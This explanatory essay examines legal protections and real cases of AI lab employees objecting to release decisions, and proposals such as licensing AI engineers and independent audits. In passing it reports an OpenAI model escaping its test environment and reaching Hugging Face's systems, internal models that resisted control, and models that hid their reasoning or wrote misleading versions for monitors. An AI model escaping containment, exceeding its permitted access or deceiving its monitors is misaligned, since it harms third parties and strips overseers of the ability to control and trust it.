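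But the directive protects only reports of breaches, so an employee who reports a danger would have to argue that her company had failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk as the AI Act requires. The act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so a report about a model used only inside the lab may not be protected. Most staff at the largest labs work in the United States, where a European court probably could not get an employee her job back.

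All these procedures may be too slow. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research. In that time, an employee who reported a concern could expect an acknowledgement from a European channel, but could not count on a monthly update under SB 53 or an answer under the directive.

### The federal bills

No federal law protects AI staff specifically. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to change that, with five co-sponsors from both parties. The sponsors wanted to counter restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements, which discouraged people from going to the government (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

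The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect reports about three kinds of problem:

- a breach of federal law connected with developing or using AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology

The second is the most important for release decisions, because it would protect a researcher even if the release was legal. She would only need to reasonably believe that the company had failed to respond properly. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, who could go to a regulator, the attorney general, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to act.

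Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal fees. If she earned $400,000 a year and won after 18 months, her doubled back pay would be $1.2 million before interest. No contract could take these rights away or force her into private arbitration.

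The bill would not require anyone to report, offer rewards like those for reporting securities fraud, or protect staff who refuse to do dangerous work. A researcher who told her manager that a model was unsafe would be protected for doing so, but if she then refused to prepare the model for release, her employer could argue that it fired her for refusing.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, compare the bill with current law using a real incident. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any existing law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government. The risk might not have reached SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but she could plausibly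 have called it a substantial and specific danger, which is the bill's standard.

The comparison is slightly unfair to SB 53, which also protects reports that a company has broken its own framework, even when the danger is small. Koch leads AIWI, which supports stronger protection. Still, the broader point is sound, because the most serious risks from a new model may be ones that no rule or promise covers yet.

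The bill has made no visible progress. According to wtfvote.us' tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the latest action was its referral to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons therefore proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment improves on the original by covering contractors, but the original already covers independent contractors, so the improvement may be smaller than they suggest. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would also protect whistleblowers.

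AI staff cannot yet rely on this amendment, because senators propose many that never become law. The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) compared it with a version that had passed only a Senate committee, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. POGO (2026), a group that monitors the federal government, had described the bill as almost done, but on November 17 Tiahrt (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*.

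*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes another, narrower proposal for the defence bill. A House subcommittee wants the Defense Department to set up a programme for reporting AI incidents, with protected disclosures. The proposal concerns the department's use of AI, not a lab's decision to release a model.

### What Anthropic's stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects its staff from retaliation for reporting suspected fraud against shareholders. The Act has protected staff at Meta and at Google, whose parent company is listed, for years.

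The act could protect an employee who raises a safety concern if the concern is also about what the company tells investors, but it does not protect safety concerns as such. Suppose Anthropic told shareholders that it followed the RSP, and an employee had good reason to believe that executives were secretly ignoring an important part of it. She could report this as possible fraud if the falsehood would matter to investors. The act would not help her if executives openly released a dangerous model and described the risks accurately, because they would have deceived nobody.

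She would have this protection even if she told only a supervisor. The Dodd-Frank Act, which created the SEC's rewards, has a separate rule against retaliation, but the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that this rule covers only people who have reported to the SEC. A researcher who wants both kinds of protection therefore needs to report to the SEC as well as internally.

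Because Anthropic is listed, its in-house lawyers who advise on its dealings with the SEC now also have a duty under SEC rules to escalate evidence of serious breaches of securities law. They could lose their licences if they don't. If the company's filings misdescribed its safety practices, a lawyer who discovered this would have a stronger legal duty to escalate it than the researcher who ran the tests.

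### How far past cases can help

Beri and Baker (2026) examined 30 past whistleblowing cases, which give some idea of what happens in practice to people who speak up, rather than what should happen under a policy or statute. Thirty cases can illustrate how employers and authorities behave, but they are too few to measure precisely how often reporting succeeds. If 15 of 30 randomly chosen whistleblowers had achieved a change, the true success rate could easily be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

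Collections of known cases also tend to include too many open conflicts, because people who went public, sued or lost their jobs are much easier to find than those whose managers quickly fixed the problem or whose reports disappeared into an anonymous hotline. Few past cases can have tested the newest protections, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the European rules for AI whistleblowers for about four months.

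### Refusing, escalating and reporting compared

In the table, "required" means that an employee is expected to act under the policy or law, "protected" means that she may act without punishment, and "absent" means that neither is true. The entries for labs' policies describe the companies' promises, which a court might not enforce.

| Policy or law | Refusing | Escalating inside | Reporting outside |
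|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | Protected if the work is misconduct | Required for misconduct; protected for safety concerns | Protected |
| Anthropic's RSP noncompliance policy | Protected if she believes the work breaches the RSP | Required | Protected by the laws below |
| SB 53 | Absent | Protected for covered employees | Protected for covered employees |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Protected if the work would break the law | Protected for breaches of law | Protected for breaches of law |
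| EU Code of Practice | Absent | Absent, though encouraged | Protected by signatories' commitments |
| EU whistleblowing directive | Absent | Protected for breaches of the AI Act | Protected for breaches of the AI Act |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, at listed companies | Absent | Protected for suspected fraud; required for some lawyers | Protected for suspected fraud |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Absent | Protected | Protected |

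## What happened when AI lab staff objected?

Staff at AI labs have objected to their employers' decisions since at least 2018, through petitions, resignations, disclosures to the press and internal arguments. Companies changed their decisions after several objections, but mostly on contracts, terms of employment or promises about future conduct. No public case clearly shows a staff objection stopping or delaying the release of a powerful model.

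The objectors appealed to their company's mission, its earlier promises or their own consciences, and none appears to have relied on a professional code. The cases therefore show what staff have achieved without a professional duty, and are only indirect evidence of what such a duty would add.

| Case | Decision at issue | How staff objected | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | A military contract | Petition, refusals and resignations | Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI weapons, until 2025 |
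| OpenAI, 2023 | The board's removal of the chief executive | Nearly all staff threatened to leave | The board reinstated him |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Agreements that stopped former staff from criticising the company | Refusal to sign and an open letter | OpenAI dropped the terms |
| OpenAI, 2025–26 | Not telling the police about a violent user | Argument inside the company | Nothing until after a mass shooting |
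| OpenAI, early 2026 | Allowing erotic conversations | An executive's internal objections | OpenAI shelved the plan after she had left |
| OpenAI and Google, early 2026 | Military use of their models | Open letter and a resignation | OpenAI signed a contract, then amended it |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Racing to build more capable models | A resignation | Public debate, but no decision clearly linked to it |
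| OpenAI, October 2026 | Launching products and fixing problems later | A resignation | Nothing announced |

### Google's promise not to build weapons

In 2017, Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In April 2018, employees sent chief executive Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". They argued that the contract would damage Google's reputation and went against its motto, "Don't be evil". More than 4,000 people eventually signed, about 5% of the workforce, and about a dozen resigned.

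Google first replied that its software was for non-offensive uses. In June, it told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year, and a few days later it published AI principles that ruled out weapons. The protest very probably caused this change. Leaked emails showed that executives had hoped the work would lead to much larger military contracts, and they had no other obvious reason to give it up.

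A smaller group, nine engineers in Google's cloud business, had some success by refusing to build a security feature that the company needed for sensitive government work. Managers postponed the feature, Bloomberg reported in June 2018. Google could presumably have found other engineers to build it, but it would have had to do so during a staff revolt.

The promise influenced at least one later decision. In October 2018, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required certifications.

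In February 2025, Google removed the promise, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Google had written the promise itself, so it needed nobody's permission to withdraw it. The protest had changed what Google did for almost seven years, but the Pentagon had continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir.

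### Military contracts in 2026

Early in 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its restrictions on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the Pentagon then cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and that OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks hours later.

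While OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take Anthropic's place, hundreds of their employees signed an open letter urging both companies to keep the same limits as Anthropic. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their description of the government's approach: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." The employees were trying to solve the problem of substitutes, which exists between companies as well as colleagues. Anthropic's refusal did little to hinder the Pentagon if another lab would accept the work.

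OpenAI signed the contract despite the letter. A few days later, it amended the contract to rule out domestic surveillance more explicitly, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the announcement. Staff objections may have contributed to the change, but customers were also cancelling their subscriptions and outside lawyers were criticising the wording. The head of OpenAI's robotics team resigned over the deal anyway.

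### The staff who overruled a board

OpenAI employees exerted the most pressure in November 2023, when the board removed Altman for not being "consistently candid". Fortune (2024) reported that Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a board member, had led the push to remove him. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Altman returned within a week of his removal, and most of the directors left.

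In the earlier illustration, 20 people who were each 90% likely to refuse, and who decided independently, would all refuse only about 12% of the time. At OpenAI, over 90% of a much larger group acted together. They could see one another's signatures, and Microsoft had offered to hire all of them, so they risked little by making the threat. Many also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and that deal was in doubt without Altman.

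The employees had bargaining power because OpenAI could not function without them. Individual professional duty contributed little to that power. The letter accused the board of undermining the company's mission, but the signatories didn't have to show that anyone had breached a standard.

They also used their power against the only people who could overrule the chief executive. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded that worries about product safety had not caused Altman's removal. Either way, the staff made it riskier for a later board to dismiss a chief executive.

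If 90% of a lab's employees made the same threat over a release, they would probably stop it. But in 2023 the employees, the chief executive and the investors mostly wanted the same result. Employees who opposed a profitable release would be risking the value of their own shares, and a rival might not offer to hire everyone.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as AI approached human-level ability. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

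The news site Vox revealed the terms in May. Within days, Altman apologised, and OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. It also told them it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. So Kokotajlo no longer stood to lose the money he had been willing to give up.

His refusal is one of the clearest cases of an individual helping to change a lab's conduct, though it was effective only after a journalist reported on leaked documents. It changed what former employees could say but did not affect OpenAI's release decisions. The agreement had also barred people from mentioning that it existed, so nobody outside the company knows how many earlier objectors it kept quiet.

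Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). That July, The Washington Post reported that some staff had felt pressured to finish safety tests on GPT-4o in about a week to meet its May launch date. The model launched on schedule. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

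In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. The signatories asked labs to stop enforcing bans on criticism, to set up a way to raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. All the signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

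The letter asked for permission to warn people and did not propose a duty to do so. The labs have since granted some of these requests. In July 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before going to a regulator, which OpenAI denied. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy that October. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questioned how much of the policy was public relations, given its timing. If it was partly public relations, that would support the view that the objectors had some effect, since OpenAI would have been responding to the damage they did to its reputation.

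### A launch and a warning at OpenAI

In January 2026, OpenAI fired its vice-president for product policy, who had argued against a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Wall Street Journal, she was concerned about harm to users and doubted that the company could keep such material away from children. OpenAI said that it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denied, and that her dismissal was unrelated to any concern she had raised.

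In March, OpenAI reportedly put the plan on hold indefinitely. Her arguments may have persuaded colleagues after she left. But OpenAI's outside advisers on well-being had also opposed the plan, and the company was cutting back on side projects. The timeline fits any of these explanations, and outsiders have no record of the executives' discussions.

The other dispute was about whether to report a user. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of a person in Canada whose conversations described gun violence. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police. In February 2026, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

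OpenAI confirmed that it had considered telling the police in 2025, but said the conversations had not met its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. The Wall Street Journal, relying on unnamed sources, reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some had urged managers to alert the police.

Later in February, OpenAI relaxed its reporting threshold and said it would have reported the account under the new rules. Eight deaths and pressure from the Canadian government explain that change much better than the argument staff had lost eight months earlier.

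The employees had no professional duty to report the user. A California psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person has a legal duty to protect that person, usually by warning them and the police. A similar duty for the staff might not have applied if the user had named no victim, but it would have given them a definite rule to cite.

### Three dismissals from OpenAI's safety teams

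Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Korbak and Balesni had helped OpenAI investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had allowed to examine the incident.

All three fired employees had recently posted about the risks of AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Korbak wrote on September 11 that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so.

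OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why it fired them.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports being given | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he received no details |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes |

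OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several violations of its rules on handling information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to the researchers' communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator, which implies that this work was part of it (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). METR declined to comment.

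Outsiders can't settle this. The researchers have published a detailed account, but it is their own, and they admit to the email incident while disputing its importance. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot reveal without exposing more confidential material or risking a lawsuit.

On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They wrote that they had acted in line with the company's mission and "within the working norms of the time". They did not cite a professional code. The joint software engineering code would have supported part of their case, because it requires engineers to disclose dangers to appropriate persons. A code that protected consultation with outside experts would have helped them more, because they could have cited a rule that predated the dispute.

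The letter recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models, and let its researchers talk openly with outside safety groups. Monitoring depends partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, which staff and other software can check for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues warned that this reasoning was becoming harder to monitor, and urged labs not to adopt designs that would make the problem worse.

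OpenAI replied that it "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. In September, before the dismissals, it had already promised outside evaluators more access, so agreeing may not have committed it to anything new.

The researchers may also have had less legal protection than someone who went to a regulator, because California's SB 53 does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR. These evaluators are often best able to understand an employee's concern, but without that protection the employee must rely on the employer's permission to share it with them.

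Wang said the message to remaining staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". NPR quoted an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Even if the memo is accurate, staff may become more cautious because they don't know what the three did and so can't tell what to avoid.

Google had a similar dispute in December 2020 with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team. Managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove her name from it, and she set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. The paper still appeared the following March, but Gebru was no longer at Google to raise the risks it described internally.

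### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on the first and largest stage of model training, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon argued that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

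Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months, and his shares would have vested after six. He told Axios that he still held shares in OpenAI (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would lead it to do so later.

Anthropic's policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework was of little use to him, because he had no breach to report. A duty to refuse work that violates a standard would not have covered his objection either. Engineering codes have the same limit, since they cover what an engineer should do about a dangerous bridge but not about an industry that builds bridges too quickly.

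Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. In response, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

Anthropic's staff largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a personal blog (paddo, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but set out a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

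When a manager agrees with an objection but continues anyway, better evidence or a better reporting channel will not change the decision. Amodei's reason for continuing was competition, which would remain even if an employee resigned.

On September 12, four days after Coxon resigned, Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. NPR described this as a response to safety concerns, which Coxon had made much more prominent. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had already expanded its evaluators' access, so OpenAI had other reasons to act. Anthropic's later delay in training its next model is even harder to attribute to Coxon, because it came more than two months after he left.

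Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI because they thought it put commercial growth ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. They gained control over their own release decisions but also gave OpenAI a strong new competitor, and competition was the main reason Coxon gave for leaving.

### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

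David Robinson worked much closer to release decisions. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an October 3 essay in The Atlantic, he announced that he had resigned after three and a half years and argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough".

An OpenAI safety employee who resigned objected to the company's practice of launching a product, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. OpenAI answered that it continued to improve its safety measures, and it has not announced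 any change in response to him.

Allan McDonald refused to sign the recommendation to launch Challenger, so Thiokol asked someone else. Robinson could have been in a similar position, but no law required his signature on a safety report, and he is not known to have refused to write one. If he had refused, OpenAI could also have asked someone else. His essay judged the company's whole approach, but he published it after giving up his role there, so OpenAI's next launch could go ahead without anyone having to answer him.

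### Fears about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on November 24 that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the labs could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people had described the internal debates to Axios. Researchers had found the models difficult or impossible to control in some tests, and some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

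Some staff thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the labs to keep future models for internal use only or to stop training new ones. Employees with direct knowledge of the issue said they feared executives would put profits before safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and pointed to a recent training delay meant to allow more time for security. Neither company said its staff's objections had led to these steps.

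The article is good evidence that serious disagreement exists, since Mills had many sources and neither company's published reply denied it. It can't show how common the fears are, because two dozen people are a tiny fraction of the two workforces and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. Objections to release could also backfire if executives respond by keeping a model internal, because outsiders would know less about it while the lab continued to use it.

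In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and for generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release. Someone who knew only that staff were worried and that Anthropic had held back a powerful model might wrongly conclude that the worries led to the decision.

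More than a thousand lab employees had raised a related concern with the US government in July. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked it to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement did not ask any lab to delay its work, so executives could support it without changing their plans.

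### Whether dissent has changed a release

OpenAI changed two release plans in the second half of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold in its safety framework. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it initially limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Later that month, it cancelled the release of Astra 6.1, which it considered unreliable and which often failed to follow instructions.

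OpenAI attributed the first change to its own framework and the second to the model's behaviour, and no public evidence links either to a particular objection. Employees must have run the tests and reported the results, so their careful work probably mattered. But reporting a bad result to a manager who wants to know is different from opposing one who wants to go ahead.

OpenAI cancelled Astra 6.1 about three weeks after Coxon resigned, but the timing is weak evidence that his resignation caused the cancellation. Lab staff objected publicly in at least six different months of 2026, so almost any delay or cancellation that year would have come soon after an objection.

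Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that staff objections influence a lab's releases. If they do, the lab delays 60% of disputed releases, and if they don't, it still delays 25% for its own reasons. These figures are invented, but with them a single delay should raise the observer's estimate only from 20% to 37.5%:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.375

Better evidence would be a document showing that executives approved a release, an employee objected, and the executives reversed their decision for the reason she gave. The anaesthesiologists' refusal in California left this kind of record because a judge had set the conditions for the execution. Labs make their decisions in private meetings, and staff who reveal what happened in them risk dismissal.

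As with engineers, the public record leaves out objections that managers quietly accept. If an evaluator persuades her manager to add a week of testing, outsiders see only the later release.

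## What would make an individual's duty bind a decision to release or use a model?

Lab staff who objected in public could embarrass their employers or quit, but executives could go ahead without them. An objection binds a lab only if going ahead without the objector is illegal or would leave the decision-makers worse off than waiting. Reformers have proposed several ways to create these conditions, and other industries have already tried some of them.

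Suppose an evaluation lead works at a large Californian lab. In its safety framework, the lab promises not to release a model as capable as its newest one until the safeguards against weapons development have withstood attacks by outside experts. The experts broke the safeguards. Engineers have since patched them, but nobody has repeated the test. The executives think the patch is good enough and want to release the model in two weeks. The lead believes releasing it without a new test would breach the framework.

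### The case for licensing AI engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposed making AI engineering a licensed profession like medicine. She starts from the premise that harmful AI comes largely from bad engineering decisions. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, developers produced hundreds of AI tools to help hospitals, some within four weeks. She cites a review that examined 62 tools for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course from chest scans and found none fit for clinical use.

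Her next premise is that nobody outside the profession will correct these decisions. Companies are racing each other, and customers can't judge what they are buying. Regulators are slow, lack expertise and are vulnerable to lobbying, while people who sue struggle to prove what went wrong inside a system. Engineers do have the expertise, and Sharma believes many of them want to do good but work for companies that reward speed.

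She would therefore require engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products. The profession would write technical and ethical standards, and a board could suspend or revoke the licence of anyone who broke them. Injured people could also sue engineers for malpractice.

The last premise is that a licence would let engineers resist their employers. Sharma points out that a hospital cannot order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them negligently. If the AI profession prohibited publishing the weights of highly capable models, Meta could not make its engineers release them. Employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance, which would give managers a reason not to ask for improper work.

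Release decisions depend mostly on this last premise, and the history of other professions supports only part of it. Stafford Hospital ran dangerously understaffed wards for years, although its doctors and nurses had to be professionally registered to work there. A structural engineer's refusal has more force because a city will not accept drawings without an engineer's seal.

Sharma comes close to proposing a seal for AI. In 1981, walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. The main engineer argued that a colleague had been responsible for the faulty part, but a committee of the civil engineers' society held that whoever seals the final design answers for all of it. Sharma suggests that whoever gives final approval to an AI product should likewise answer for everything from the choice of training data to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.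 However, the penalty she describes comes after a bad release. Refusing to approve a model would stop its release only if the law also required a licensed person's approval.

Sharma restated her case in an interview for Gosier's *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers* (2026), published in October. She said a recognised profession would let engineers dissent from an order without having to resign. But she now put more weight on culture, and said the change was "not a quick fix, like passing a law that AI engineers need licenses". Engineers would first need to meet freely, share information and develop common norms. That may be hard at labs that restrict what staff can tell outsiders.

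BCS has made a similar call. In a September speech, its deputy president, Emma Logan, compared AI developers with doctors, lawyers and architects, and said that professionals must sometimes challenge a decision "even if doing so is awkward" (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). BCS is leading a consortium for the UK government that aims to lay the foundations for a profession of AI assurance, in which qualified people check AI systems. In a BCS survey, four in five members wanted recognised ethical training or certification.

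The survey found demand for a qualification among people who had already chosen to join a professional society, so it is weaker evidence of demand among developers in general. Few software engineers took the licensing exam that American states once offered. BCS would also need to strengthen its code before a qualification based on it could help the lead, because the code only requires members to point out the risks of an instruction.

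### Is there a standard for a licensing board to enforce?

Critics can object to licensing AI engineers on the grounds that their field has no agreed body of knowledge, as ACM did with software engineers in 1999. Bryan Choi, a law professor who has argued for treating software developers as professionals, doubts that courts should treat AI engineers that way, because their field is so new and has so little consensus.

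Sharma replies that a field's immaturity is a reason to professionalise, since licensing forces it to develop standards. She describes American medicine in the mid-1800s, when perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write. Licensing, longer courses and entrance exams helped drive out incompetent doctors. Doctors still don't always know why a drug works, but the profession can set a minimum standard of care.

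Her reply is persuasive about gross incompetence but less so about a disputed release. Under the malpractice standard she favours, courts would judge an engineer by what responsible colleagues do, and would protect minority opinions that have respectable support. This would shield honest engineers from unfair lawsuits, but it would also protect an evaluator who agreed with the executives that the patch was good enough, if some respected experts shared that view.

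Good standards also take time to write. Sharma's template is the American psychiatrists' diagnostic manual, which took thousands of experts six years to produce. A lab may release several generations of models in that time.

A narrower standard could avoid much of this problem. Evaluators who disagree about how safe a model is may still agree that nobody should approve it after it fails a required test, unless the test has been repeated. Auditors follow many such rules, which specify what evidence they must have and leave the conclusion to their judgement. The lead's case would be easy to decide under such a rule.

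### Company staff, foreign labs and AI models

A licensing requirement can't constrain people whom the law exempts, and AI labs would have a strong reason to ask for their own version of the industrial exemption. Sharma would not exempt staff who build commercial products, but she would exempt people "exploring the bounds of this new technology in research labs", because they are not building systems for the public. A lab could claim that exemption for much of its internal use by describing it as research.

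Another objection is that the work would move to countries without licensing. Sharma herself told Gosier that American labs are unlikely to slow down unless competitor countries do too, since China is producing comparably powerful models. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to move by applying the rule to any company that sells in their country, wherever it is based. American regulators already require foreign accounting firms to register if they audit companies listed in the United States. A similar rule could cover foreign models sold to Americans, but not a model that a foreign lab used only at home. It would also be hard to enforce against models that anyone can download.

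AI models are also doing more of the work, and a professional board cannot discipline a model by threatening its career. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is uncertain. But if it is about right, a duty that applied only to work led by people would have covered over 99% of this work in February but only 74% in August.

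Licensing the person who gives final approval would be better than licensing everyone who builds the model. Under the Kansas City rule, she would be responsible for the whole product, no matter who or what had made each part. But she would have to understand work that neither she nor her colleagues had done. If models also ran the safety tests and wrote the reports, she might have no independent evidence to justify refusing.

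### Who would control the board?

Licensed professions sometimes use their boards to keep competitors out. Sharma notes that American states require, on average, ten times as many days of training for cosmetologists as for emergency medical technicians. Boards can also lower their standards, or fail to enforce them because they lack staff and money.

Sharma proposes that the federal government fund the board properly, fill at least half of its seats with people who do not practise AI engineering, and perhaps give enforcement to a separate agency. Competition law is another check. In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled against a North Carolina dental board, run mostly by practising dentists, that had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. Sharma also argues that licensing individuals is less likely to entrench large companies than licensing companies or models, because an engineer can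 take her licence to a start-up.

These safeguards protect better against high barriers to entry than against weak standards. Many of the people who understand the most capable models work for a few labs or hold shares in them. Board members from outside the industry could outvote them but would often depend on them for technical advice. An AI board would probably be more tempted to approve the labs' existing practices than to demand too much of them.

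### Independent auditors

Illinois has chosen to have outsiders check the company instead of licensing its staff, under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the act broadly follows the California and New York laws, but that only Illinois requires an independent audit.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's requirements, including its own safety framework, and describes any material deviation. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the lead auditor must sign the report. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's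 payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

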